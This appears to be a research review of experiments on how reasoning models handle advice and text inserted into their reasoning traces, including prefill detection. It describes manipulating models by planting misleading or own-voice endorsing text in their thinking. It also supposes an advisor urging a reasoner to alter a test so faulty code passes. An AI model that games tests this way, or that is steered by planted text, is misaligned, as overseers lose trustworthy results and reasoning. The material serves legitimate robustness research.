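Whether advice helps depends on how well the reasoner would have done alone. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), 42 model versions tried to reach a target on small maps. They succeeded in 78.84% of episodes with helpful directions and 3.77% with misleading ones. That gap doesn't show how much the helpful directions raised the success rate or the misleading ones lowered it, because the study initially had no unaided attempts for comparison. The researchers added them later.

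Kawada and Kellis measured how often each model solved each problem unaided, then showed it a near miss, which in the arithmetic tests was the right answer plus one. On problems that a model almost never solved, this wrong suggestion raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. It lowered the rate from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems the model usually solved, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems it always solved. A near miss can help because it brings a model that can't find the answer close to the right number, which is consistent with the tilt spreading to nearby answers. In eight of the nine models, help turned to harm at a single point, where the model's unaided success rate was between 16% and 47%.

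The reliability an advisor needs can be calculated. Let G be the reasoner's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after correct advice and P₋ its accuracy after wrong advice. As long as correct advice leads to better results than wrong advice, consulting raises accuracy when the advisor is right more often than

(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

In another example with invented numbers, an advisor is right 60% of the time. On hard problems, the reasoner is right 30% of the time alone, 90% after correct advice and 20% after wrong advice. The advisor's accuracy is above the threshold of 0.10/0.70, or 14%, so its advice raises the reasoner's accuracy from 30% to 62%. On easier problems, the reasoner is right 80% of the time alone, 95% after correct advice and 40% after wrong advice. The threshold is then 0.40/0.55, or 73%, so the same advisor lowers the reasoner's accuracy from 80% to 73%.

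In all nine models, the threshold varied so widely that a near-miss advisor of almost any fixed reliability would help on some problems and harm on others. A rule based only on the advisor's track record therefore can't be ideal for such a model. Still, always consulting was a reasonable default. With an advisor that was right 80% of the time, accuracy was at most 9.5 percentage points lower than if the model consulted only when that would help, while never consulting lowered it by 18 to 35 points. These estimates assume that problems are spread evenly from those the model solves 10% of the time to those it solves 90% of the time. A model that mostly works on problems it can already solve would lose more accuracy by always consulting.

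### Advisors that share the reasoner's errors

The Bayesian tilt depends on which mistakes the advisor makes as well as how many. Suppose an advisor is right 70% of the time and proposes 137 for the sum above. The reasoner should multiply the odds of 137 against 127 by

0.70 / (0.30 × ν)

where ν is the share of the advisor's wrong answers that would be 137 if the truth were 127. If the advisor has the same weakness as the reasoner and ν is 50%, the odds go from 0.125 to about 0.58, and the reasoner should keep 127. If ν is 1%, the odds go to about 29, and it should switch. The two advisors are equally accurate, but a mistake that both models tend to make is much weaker evidence when the advisor repeats it.

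A reasoner is unlikely to know ν, and current models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that agreement on errors is higher among more accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

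In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The researchers suggest overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because they measure each error against an outcome nobody could have known for certain. Two forecasters who both said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had learned anything wrong.

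*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids that difficulty by using questions that ask for estimates of known quantities. Across 105 pairs of small models, the two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that reduce the influence of extreme cases. Errors weren't detectably more correlated when both models came from the same family. Choosing an advisor from another company may therefore help less than a developer would hope, although the results from 2025 suggest it sometimes helps.

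A standard formula, which Shao and colleagues cite, shows what such correlations cost. If k sources have normally distributed errors of equal size with correlation ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With ρ at 0.65, a reasoner and one advisor are worth about 1.2 independent models, and fifteen such models are worth about 1.5.

Telling the reasoner to allow for repeated evidence can make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues instructed models to count each source once, however many reports it had sent. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers also got worse with independent reports, but improved when each source's three reports were copies. Kawada and Kellis found that models mostly discount an identical repeat of an earlier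 message without being told to. But two advisors with the same training will usually word their advice differently, so the text would not show that they share a mistake.

### Checks that do not control the answer

A reasoner that checked each suggestion might still avoid these problems. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a solution must satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". Finding a solution is hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the list.

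Twelve models received proposed solutions that each broke at least one condition. When asked in a separate conversation whether the solutions were valid, and allowed to show their working, eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of them and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When the same solutions arrived as advice, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B, which had rejected all of the solutions, adopted all of them as advice.

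The comparison is uneven because the models could write out their working when judging a solution but not when answering the puzzle. When Kawada and Kellis limited the verdict to one word, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. For most models, then, the adoption rate shows that being able to check a solution doesn't help if they don't run the check while answering, not that they noticed the violation and ignored it. Many were also unlikely to find a correct answer themselves. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided.

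Results in physics and molecular biology support the stronger claim better. In most of the cases tested there, the models adopted a wrong answer about as often whether or not they had rejected it earlier. The exception was a task on matching DNA strands, where checking is easiest. When the models were allowed to write out their working as part of the answer, ten of the twelve hardly did so. Gemma-4-31B did, and it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the shortest third of its responses and 21% in the longest third, compared with 93% when it had to answer at once. At least some models can evidently use longer reasoning to check an answer.

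The strongest evidence comes from changing the models' internal states. A simple classifier could tell from the internal states of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whether a wrong answer to a sum had the right last digit. The researchers then shifted each model's state along the direction that encoded this difference. As the shift grew, Gemma's acceptance of the suggested answers rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's hardly changed. Llama's internal states encoded the difference at least as clearly as Gemma's, but Llama didn't use that information when deciding whether to accept an answer.

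In another experiment on Llama, the researchers split the model's internal state into a part related to the words it could say about its judgement and a remainder. They swapped each part between a run that adopted the suggestion and one that didn't. Llama adopted the suggestion on 28 of 60 problems without a swap, on the same 28 after they swapped the word-related part, and on none after they swapped the remainder. Before answering, it called the suggested value correct on 58 of the 60 problems in all three conditions. After answering, its verdict matched the answer it had just given, and it called all 60 suggestions incorrect when the researchers had swapped the remainder.

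The stated verdict therefore didn't produce the answer in this case, and the later verdict was closer to a report of what the model had done. The swaps gave similar results in Qwen3-8B. But the clean separation depends on how the internal state is divided. With a different method, the interpretable part accounted for 75% of the effect. The experiments show that a stated check doesn't necessarily control the answer, but they don't establish how often it does in models that reason at length.

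A reasoner asked to evaluate its advisor's judgement may do so sensibly without using the evaluation to reach its answer. A more direct test than reading the evaluation would be to change it and see whether the answer changes, much as Lanham and colleagues did with the steps of a reasoning trace.

### Bare verdicts and verdicts with reasons

An advisor's reasons give the other model something to check, but they can also make bad advice more harmful. Ni (2026), *Position Matters More Than Channel*, used 300 questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost always answered correctly. The model's built-in thinking was off, but it wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before each answer. A bare "the answer is X", where X was wrong, did the most harm when placed just after the answer options, raising the error rate from about 1% to 21.7%. When a persuasive false argument accompanied the claim, the error rate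 was highest with the text placed before the question, at 67.2%.

The position of the advice mattered more than whether it appeared in the developer's or the user's message. Moving it from the end of the developer's message to the top of the user's message, still before the question, changed the error rate by only a few points. Attributing the advice to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points for a bare claim and 25 for one with an argument. Confident wording raised it by 16 and 27 points, respectively.

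Ni also tested the effect of advice after the model had already answered, using 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time. In half of the comparison shown here, the model's earlier reasoning and answer were already in the conversation when the advice arrived.

| Advice | What the table counts | No earlier answer in view | Own full answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, bare | Correct answers given up | 27.6% | 1.9% |
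| Wrong, with a false argument | Correct answers given up | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Correct, bare | Wrong answers corrected | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct, with a true argument | Wrong answers corrected | 95.0% | 71.4% |

An advisor's intuition, given without reasons, influences the reasoner much more before it has worked on a problem than afterwards, whether the intuition is right or wrong. Advice with reasons, right or wrong, keeps more of its influence after the reasoner has started work. A developer who waits for a first attempt before passing on an intuition is therefore better protected against a bad advisor, but loses most of the benefit of a good one.

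The earlier answer gave about the same protection against wrong advice when Ni presented it as another participant's work, although the experiment couldn't rule out a difference of five points. This is some evidence against the idea that models give special weight to text because it is their own. The protection seems to have come from the worked solution, regardless of its apparent author. But the answer was an earlier message in a conversation with one model, not a passage inside a trace.

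If an advisor does give reasons, stating a specific finding is more useful than telling the model to check. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined damaging errors by a model playing puzzle games. In most cases, the model had the evidence it needed but had misread it. Five sentences of advice to check the evidence didn't improve its next step, while a note stating the missed fact did. Improving the next step may not improve the final result, though. A package that included such notes produced no detectable gain over whole games, with average scores of 18.84 without it and 19.19 with it.

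Training can make a model less likely to keep an answer it inherits from another model. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes two agents, the first of which made a wrong estimate. Before training, the second agent continued from that estimate and kept the wrong answer, but after training it re-examined the first agent's draft and corrected it.

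## Whether the model can use good advice and discard bad advice

An advisor that is sometimes wrong is most useful to a reasoner that can tell its good advice from its bad. The size of the advice's effect on answers doesn't measure this ability, because a reasoner that often changes its answer may do so as readily for bad advice as for good. Li and Goyal therefore measured two abilities separately by inserting text into the model's reasoning trace. Recoverability is how often the model still answers correctly after misleading text. Guidability is how often correct partial reasoning from a stronger model helps the original model solve a problem it couldn't solve alone.

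### How the two tests work

The recoverability test starts from questions the model can already answer. The researchers cut the model's trace at one of five points, from the start to 80% of the way through. They added the words "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of a trace the same model had written for a different question. All of this went inside the thinking tags, and the model continued from there. If it followed the inserted reasoning, it would solve the wrong problem. In the bridge example, the inserted text might be a long passage about a tunnel in another city.

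The guidability test uses questions the weaker model solved at most once in eight attempts. A stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) worked on each question, and the researchers put the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its trace at the start of the weaker model's thinking. They left out the weaker model's own reasoning, which might already have contained a mistake. In both tests, they scored only the final answer.

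The table gives maths results, in percentages, for six of the 15 open-weight models. "Solved alone" is the average over five sets of maths problems. The recoverability test uses questions that all 15 models had answered correctly eight times out of eight. The strongest models had too few unsolved questions for the guidability test.

| Model | Solved alone | Recoverability | Guidability |
|---|---|---|---|
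| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 6.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 8.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 9.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | not tested |

Average recoverability was 74.9% in maths and 59.1% in coding. Skill at maths did not predict recoverability. Of the 15 models, AM-Thinking-32B was the best at solving problems alone and the second worst at recovering, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered almost every time. A developer therefore can't use benchmark scores to choose a reasoner for an advisor system.

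Taking the misleading text from other models changed 14 of the 15 scores by less than 5 points, so the difficulty evidently doesn't depend on the inserted text being in the model's own style.

### Correct reasoning that the model cannot finish

On the questions that all ten models in the maths guidability test had found too hard, no model averaged above 9.2% across the four lengths of guidance, though R1-Qwen-32B reached 14.2% with the longest. Even these low scores may overstate the benefit, because a question could count as too hard even if a model solved it once in eight attempts (12.5%), so some of the successes might have happened without guidance.

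Scores were higher, at 19.7% to 35.0%, on the questions that each model found hard. However, an average of 18.6% of the guiding texts already contained the correct answer. When R1-Qwen-1.5B was given 80% of the guide's trace, that text contained the correct answer in 46.2% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 43.0%, so it must sometimes have failed to use a correct answer it was given.

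On questions the models could always solve alone, they were still right at least 98% of the time after reading the guidance, so it didn't confuse them in general. They seem unable to complete a hard argument that another model has begun. In Ni's experiment, correct advice with a true argument fixed most wrong answers, but that advice stated the answer. The two experiments used different models and questions, but together they suggest that a reasoner adopts a stated conclusion much more easily than it finishes someone else's reasoning. Sending half a solution to a much weaker reasoner may therefore be of little use.

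Coding guidability looks much better, at up to 47.3% on the shared questions. To find out how much of this came from the models' own reasoning, Li and Goyal ended the thinking right after the guiding text, so the model had to answer at once. R1-Qwen-1.5B averaged 40.1% when it could continue reasoning and 39.6% when it couldn't. With 80% of the guide's trace, three of the seven models did at least as well without further reasoning, and the other four gained only 1 to 5 points from it, so most of the performance in these cases came from the guide's text.

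This doesn't explain all the coding results. OpenThinker3-1.5B scored 29.4% with the shortest guidance and 10.4% when it had to answer immediately, so it did build on the guidance.

### Spotting a bad thought and recovering from it

A passage about a different problem is an unusual kind of bad advice. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested four kinds of unhelpful text on maths, science and coding questions:

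- uninformative thoughts, which ramble without mentioning anything specific to the question
- irrelevant thoughts, which solve an unrelated question
- misdirecting thoughts, which solve a slightly altered version of the question
- incorrect thoughts, which address the right question but reach a wrong answer

The researchers first showed each thought to five R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and asked whether it was helpful. Most of the models correctly identified the uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, and larger models did better. The researchers then placed the same thoughts at the start of the models' own thinking and let the models continue from there, so they could reconsider. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by up to 92% of its original level.

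The large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but the gap between spotting a bad thought and recovering from it was widest for this type. The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant thoughts. In 28, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but it checked only the steps and never detected that it was solving the wrong problem. A phrase such as "let me check" in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has examined the advice it received.

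Of the four types, incorrect thoughts are the most like a bad judgement that comes with reasons. All the models struggled even to identify these thoughts, and they were better at solving the questions themselves than at judging a finished solution.

Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones. Even then, accuracy was at most about half its level without the inserted thought.

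Unexpectedly, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest after the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. In a related safety test, larger R1 models resisted manipulation better than smaller ones when it appeared in the user's message, but not when it appeared in their own thinking. A developer can't assume that a model which handles bad advice well in the prompt will also handle it well in its reasoning.

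### When models do recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested nine open-weight models on problems that all of them could solve, and changed each trace at one of five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step from another model. Others were noise or deliberate errors, such as an invented mathematical fact. The model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the answers were right.

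Most models were robust nearly every time, and larger models generally did better. The strongest stayed robust more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps in a row, with time to reason after each. This seems to contradict the finding that larger models recover less well, but Li and Goyal's results by position suggest an explanation. The table shows recoverability percentages for three R1 models of different sizes.

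| Model | Text inserted at the start | At the start, after the model's own first paragraph | 20% of the way through | 80% of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 44.0 | 89.0 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 48.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 88.5 |

The largest model was the worst of the three when the misleading text came at the start of the trace and the best when it came late. Yang and colleagues inserted their text before any of the model's own reasoning. von Recum and colleagues always kept some of that reasoning, and most of their changes affected a single step, so the disruption was smaller and their models had more correct text to return to.

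The model's first paragraph usually just restates the question. Keeping that paragraph improved recovery at the start of the trace in all 15 models, although LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B still did poorly. In the Thinking Intervention experiments, a single inserted sentence had the most influence at the start of the trace, so a bad judgement can also do the most damage there. A developer who wants to insert an advisor's judgement at that point could let the reasoner restate the question first.

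Recovery often begins with an expression of doubt. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share jumped immediately after a trace was changed and returned to normal within about five sentences. Inserting a correct step from another model could also trigger doubt. In one example, the model wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. A good reasoner would treat advice the same way, and the model did so even though the step wasn't labelled as coming from another model.

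Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the trace, even though this added no errors. Paraphrasing reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes. An advisor that tidies up a reasoner's trace could therefore do harm even if everything it writes is true.

Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted text helped mainly when that text was unrelated to the problem. At the earliest insertion position, "Wait" raised robustness by 20.5 points after an unrelated passage but by only about 1 point after a wrong fact. Checking the inserted text also made the reasoning longer. After a wrong fact, most models wrote 10 to 22% more than in their original traces, but the smallest wrote 66% more, and one larger model wrote nearly five times as much as in its original trace.

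*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models recover from a damaged reasoning trace by ignoring it and solving the problem again. The researchers removed the question, so models had only the damaged trace to work from. Models still reached correct answers, and larger ones did so more often, which means they were repairing the reasoning. However, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that early errors in a model's traces typically carried through to the end. It analyzed only traces with wrong final answers, so it would have missed errors that the model later corrected.

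### New information that the model needs

Recovery means rejecting text, so a model could do well at it by distrusting everything. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested the opposite problem, in which the inserted text is true and the model needs it to answer correctly. They altered a maths or programming problem, let the model start on the altered version, and inserted a correction between 10% and 90% of the way through its reasoning. In one case, the correction changed the lowest allowed score from 0 to 1. They had warned the model in the prompt that the user might send corrections between special tags.

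Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. About 80% of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and continues with its original plan. One model wrote that the user's update contradicted the original statement and might be a mistake, then went back to its earlier result. gpt-oss-20b rarely showed self-doubt. The same behaviour helped models recover from bad insertions in the previous experiments, so a developer who suppresses it to make good advice more effective may remove some of the protection against bad advice.

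To fix this, the researchers inserted a few sentences in the model's own voice directly after the correction, stating that it had verified the update came from the user and that it needed to change its reasoning. This solved the problem on two easier sets of maths questions and reduced it on competition maths and programming. A reworded version worked about as well.

The experiment is good evidence that own-voice insertion makes a model more willing to accept advice, but the method doesn't improve the model's ability to tell good advice from bad. Every correction in the experiment was true and useful. The model had not verified any of them, and the inserted sentences would presumably have made it more willing to accept a false correction too.

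Wu and colleagues also delivered the correction as a new user message. This worked better than inserting the correction into the trace without the added endorsement, but slightly worse than inserting it with the endorsement. A real change of speaker therefore gave much of the same benefit as the endorsement. The comparison is imperfect because two of the three main models had trouble resuming their reasoning in the correct format after a new message.

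Revising usually took less reasoning than starting again. On the programming problems, gpt-oss-20b never used more than 110% of the reasoning it needed without a correction, even when the correction came late.

### Source labels and wrong directions

In principle, the advisor's identity should help a model decide how much to trust the advice. *Labels, Sources and Routes* tested only whether models treat a proposed answer differently when the prompt names them as its author. Across 40 model versions, models rated the same text 0.105 points more reliable on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them instead of another model. But when the proposed answer was wrong and the model had to give the final answer, all 34 versions in the matched comparison corrected every error under either label.

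A perfect score under both labels can't reveal a difference between them. On harder questions, 18 versions corrected wrong answers about equally often under both labels, with an estimated difference of 0.11 percentage points and an interval from −1.25 to 1.45. A model can evidently rate work more highly when it is labelled as its own and still correct it. But the labels were in the prompt, so this doesn't show how a model treats a sentence inside its reasoning trace.

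Small changes in presentation can also alter answers without changing overall accuracy. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after the researchers renamed the answer options, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. When the researchers repeated the original prompt unchanged, four answers changed. Anyone measuring an advisor's effect needs to repeat the original prompt in the same way for comparison, because some answers will change even without the advisor.

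The same study used maps to separate the benefit of good directions from the harm of bad ones. A model moved from place to place in search of a target worth 1 point. The misleading directions led to a decoy worth 0.7 points, but the model still had enough moves to continue to the target. The table shows how many of 192 attempts reached the target. In the first three rows, the model saw only its surroundings and its history. In the last two, it also saw the complete map with every reward.

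| What the model received | Command A | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 38 | 31 | 25 |
| Good directions | 179 | 192 | 190 |
| Bad directions | 22 | 38 | 8 |
| Full map, no advice | 136 | 153 | 9 |
| Full map, bad directions | 100 | 127 | 11 |

Without the map, good directions helped enormously, while bad ones had a much smaller and less consistent effect. The models were unlikely to find the target alone, so bad directions could not lower their success much. With the full map, Command A and GPT-4.1-mini had all the information they needed to reject the bad directions, but the directions still lowered their success by 18.8 and 13.5 percentage points. Gemini's results with the full map are weak evidence about the effect of advice, because more than 90% of those attempts ended when an answer hit its length limit.

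Bad directions lowered success by 44.8 points for Command A and 34.4 points for GPT-4.1-mini on maps where the good and bad routes started with different moves. On maps where the two routes started the same way, bad directions raised both models' success by 7.3 points, perhaps because even the bad route took them part of the way. These were different sets of maps, so some other feature may explain the contrast.

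### Evidence on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Von Recum and colleagues published in 2026 but tested older models, and the map experiment used three models from 2025. This is partly because experiments on inserted text need a reasoning trace that outsiders can edit, and the companies behind the leading models don't allow that.

The clearest results on current models are for evidence labelled with its reliability. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed independent reports of this kind almost perfectly. Newer models may well have become better at handling misleading text in their reasoning traces too, but benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model recovers from such text, which is a reason not to assume they have.

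### How training affects recovery

Li and Goyal trained small models to find out why recoverability varies so much. They started with distillation, using three teachers that solve maths problems about equally well: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. They trained the student models only on traces that led to correct answers. After 300 training steps, students of AM-Thinking-32B solved about as many problems as the others but recovered significantly less often.

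The students picked up the weakness from traces that contained no wrong answers, so Li and Goyal conclude that it lies in the style of reasoning. This is consistent with von Recum and colleagues' finding about doubt, although Li and Goyal didn't test whether some teachers expressed doubt more often than others.

Next, they used reinforcement learning to train two of AM-Thinking-32B's students whose progress had levelled off. Recoverability rose by 15.3–28.9%, enough to close the gap with students of the other teachers. Guidability rose by 8.3–8.7%, and scores on ordinary problems rose by 5.4–7.6%. This may be because imitation shows a student only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering from them.

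Reinforcement learning alone isn't enough, though. AM-Thinking-32B was also trained with it, after distillation on 2.84 million examples, and its recoverability was still among the lowest.

The last experiment tested small, carefully selected training sets. LIMO-32B learned from 817 examples and had the lowest maths recoverability of all. When Li and Goyal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 600 or 800 selected examples, its recoverability was not always worse than with 8,000 or more. But recoverability differed widely between versions saved at different points in training, even when they solved similar numbers of problems. A developer using a set this small would need to test each version's recoverability before choosing one.

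### Learning when to ask for help

None of this training involved an advisor. *Sibyl* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, to decide when to consult a larger one, Qwen3.7-Max. At each step of a task, the small model could either act or call the advisor. If it called, the advisor received the current situation and returned one action, which the system carried out directly.

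Training had three stages. In the first, the small model learned to do the task without help during its attempts, because a model that can barely do the task may overuse its advisor. In the second, the researchers looked for moments when a single piece of help would have changed the outcome. They replayed failed attempts, replaced one of the small model's actions with the advisor's, and let the small model finish. If the attempt now succeeded, they used that moment as an example of when to ask.

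The third stage was reinforcement learning with an added signal for consulting. For a given situation, this was

average result after asking − average result after acting alone

A call to the advisor earned extra credit only if attempts that asked for advice in that situation did better than attempts that didn't. Giving this credit no weight, or too much, worsened the balance between success and the number of calls.

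The two tasks were household chores in a text-based world and purchases in a simulated online shop. The table compares Sibyl with the best method that used the larger model only during training. All figures are percentages.

| Small model and task | Success with help only in training | Success with Sibyl | Steps the advisor took | Advisor's success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, chores | 91.7 | 95.2 | 7.7 | 82.4 |
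| 0.6 billion, shop | 80.6 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 46.4 |
| 1.7 billion, chores | 92.0 | 97.4 | 2.8 | 82.4 |
| 1.7 billion, shop | 77.3 | 84.6 | 3.1 | 46.4 |

In three of the four cases, a few calls to the advisor raised success above what either model achieved alone. In the shopping task, the smallest model called its advisor for almost two-thirds of its steps and completed no more purchases than a model that never called, although it scored higher on partial matches. In both tasks, calling at random about as often worked much less well, so the small model had learned something about when to ask.

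The model hadn't learned to evaluate advice, because it couldn't refuse an action once it had asked. *RelayLLM* (2026) is closer to inserted reasoning. A small model issues a command that lets a larger model write a chosen number of tokens in the small model's response, and the small model then continues from them. Its rewards depend on whether it can solve the question alone, only with help, or not at all, so it too learns when to ask.

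*BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a method that weighs advice by the advisor's record. The system estimates how reliable each advisor is on the current question and gives more weight to the reliable ones. It consults advisors only if it expects a better result than the reasoner would get alone, so a stronger reasoner needs a more reliable advisor for consulting to be worthwhile.

### Does training make the reasoner defer?

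One argument against training the reasoner to work with an advisor at all is that it will learn to accept everything a stronger advisor says. Accepting a stronger advisor's advice usually leads to success, and the training rewards success. The reasoner then stops being a check on the advisor, which matters most when a developer wants the weaker model to make the final decision because they trust it more.

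A simple model shows when the argument holds. Let p be the advisor's accuracy and G the reasoner's accuracy when it works alone. Suppose the reasoner checks each piece of advice, rejects a share d of the wrong advice and a share f of the correct advice, and uses its own answer whenever it rejects. If its own accuracy is the same in both cases, checking raises the success rate only when

(1 − p) · d · G > p · f · (1 − G)

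The left side is the share of questions on which the reasoner replaces wrong advice with a correct answer, and the right side is the share on which it replaces correct advice with a wrong answer.

Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time, the reasoner is right 60% of the time on its own, and the reasoner's check on the advice catches half of the wrong advice. Accepting all advice gives a 95% success rate. If the check also rejects 5% of the correct advice, success falls to 94.6%, and training would favour dropping the check. If it rejects only 2%, success rises to 95.7%, and training would favour keeping it. Training therefore won't always teach the reasoner to accept all advice, but the pressure to do so grows as the advisor improves. The check can reject up to 3.9% of correct advice before it lowers success when the advisor is right 95% of the time, but only 0.8% when the advisor is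 right 99% of the time.

The argument is stronger for advice that is harmful but still earns the reward. Suppose the advisor recommends changing a test so that faulty code passes. If the reward depends only on passing the test, a reasoner that recognises the cheat and refuses will lose reward. Better checking doesn't solve this, because training on task success rewards following the harmful advice.

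The available experiments support the worry only in part. Fang and colleagues designed their first training stage to prevent overuse of the advisor, but the smallest model still relied on it heavily in the shop. The larger of the two small models hardly called it, so dependence is not inevitable. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner that always consulted a language model did worse on two simple navigation tasks than one that never did, because the advisor's poorer actions replaced those of a learner that was improving. Rewarding success would discourage deference there, but only because the advisor was no longer better than the learner.

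Leaving the reasoner untrained avoids giving it an incentive to defer to the advisor, but doesn't make it good at judging advice. For example, GPT-4.1 mini became less accurate when it received comments from an untrained advisor. A developer could instead include bad advice in the training and reward the reasoner for rejecting it. In the two-agent experiment in *Thinking Outside the Box*, training taught the second agent to re-examine a wrong draft, which suggests that models can learn this. If the advice is to cheat, the developer would also need a reward that detects cheating, because a reward based only on the test result would teach the reasoner to follow the advice.

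## Whether the model recognises inserted text and reports its influence

Suppose someone inserts "So it's B" into the reasoner's trace in the bridge example, just after reasoning that pointed to A. The model might notice that it didn't write the sentence (detection). It might go back to A (resistance). If it answers B and someone asks why, it might name the inserted sentence as a cause (disclosure). A model can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can go back to A while believing the sentence was its own mistake. It can also explain that it answered B because its reasoning had concluded B, while believing that conclusion was its own.

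### Detection and resistance on harmless questions

A model may reject a harmful inserted sentence because it is harmful, without noticing that someone else wrote it. To avoid this confusion, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used everyday preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model 1,527 such questions, each in seven wordings, and kept only those on which it chose the same option every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had 652.

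The researchers then put text into the model's side of the conversation in one of three places:

- the thinking, as a passage of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence
- the start of the reply, as about 25 words that also broke off
- an earlier reply, as a complete answer, after which the user asked for one final choice

In the main tests, the inserted text argued for the option the model normally rejected. GPT-5 judged whether the model's final choice matched that option. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning. The table gives percentages for Opus 4.5.

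| Where the inserted text stood | Flagged as foreign | Flagged but followed | Usual choice, nothing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Start of the reply | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier reply | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Opus never flagged unaltered text, so when it said that text was not its own, it was right. But it missed about two-thirds of the insertions in its thinking and at the start of its replies, and nine-tenths of those in earlier replies. Across all the models, positions and directions, detection of insertions and resistance to them had a correlation of only 0.08.

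In one case, the inserted opening praised a weekend in the city. Opus continued with jazz clubs and cafés, then described the peace of the countryside and chose the countryside, its usual preference. When asked, it claimed all of the text as its own. About 40% of the replies in which Opus resisted gave no sign of a change of mind, so someone monitoring the model would read an argument for one option followed by an unexplained choice of the other.

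Resistance depended mainly on what the text argued for. All eight models were much more likely to depart from text that opposed their preference than from text that supported it. Detection depended more on style, at least in the Claude models. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, three Claude models' odds of detecting it rose by factors of 4.7 to 22.7, while resistance hardly changed. Rewording did not affect detection in Gemini 3 Flash.

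The researchers had asked Opus itself to write the insertions used for the table's figures. They then showed it five of its own ordinary replies as examples and had it write new insertions. Detection fell from 34% to 6% in the thinking, and from 35% and 9% to zero in the other two positions. Resistance also fell, but by less.

The researchers repeated the experiment with more serious questions, using statements about seeking power and simple moral judgements. Opus resisted 86.8% of the insertions in its thinking, up from 48.7%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text) fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, where 50% is guessing. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. In one conversation, a planted reply condemned waking a niece for school. Opus reversed the judgement and said its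 first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

These detection rates are low partly because of how the researchers asked. When they let Opus reason first, or described the signs of a prefill, it did better in every position, and under the most favourable conditions it caught 95% of the insertions in its thinking. An advisor system would seldom include such a question, though. In another experiment, 14 models continued conversations in which the researchers had replaced an earlier reply. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement unprompted, and they rarely did so.

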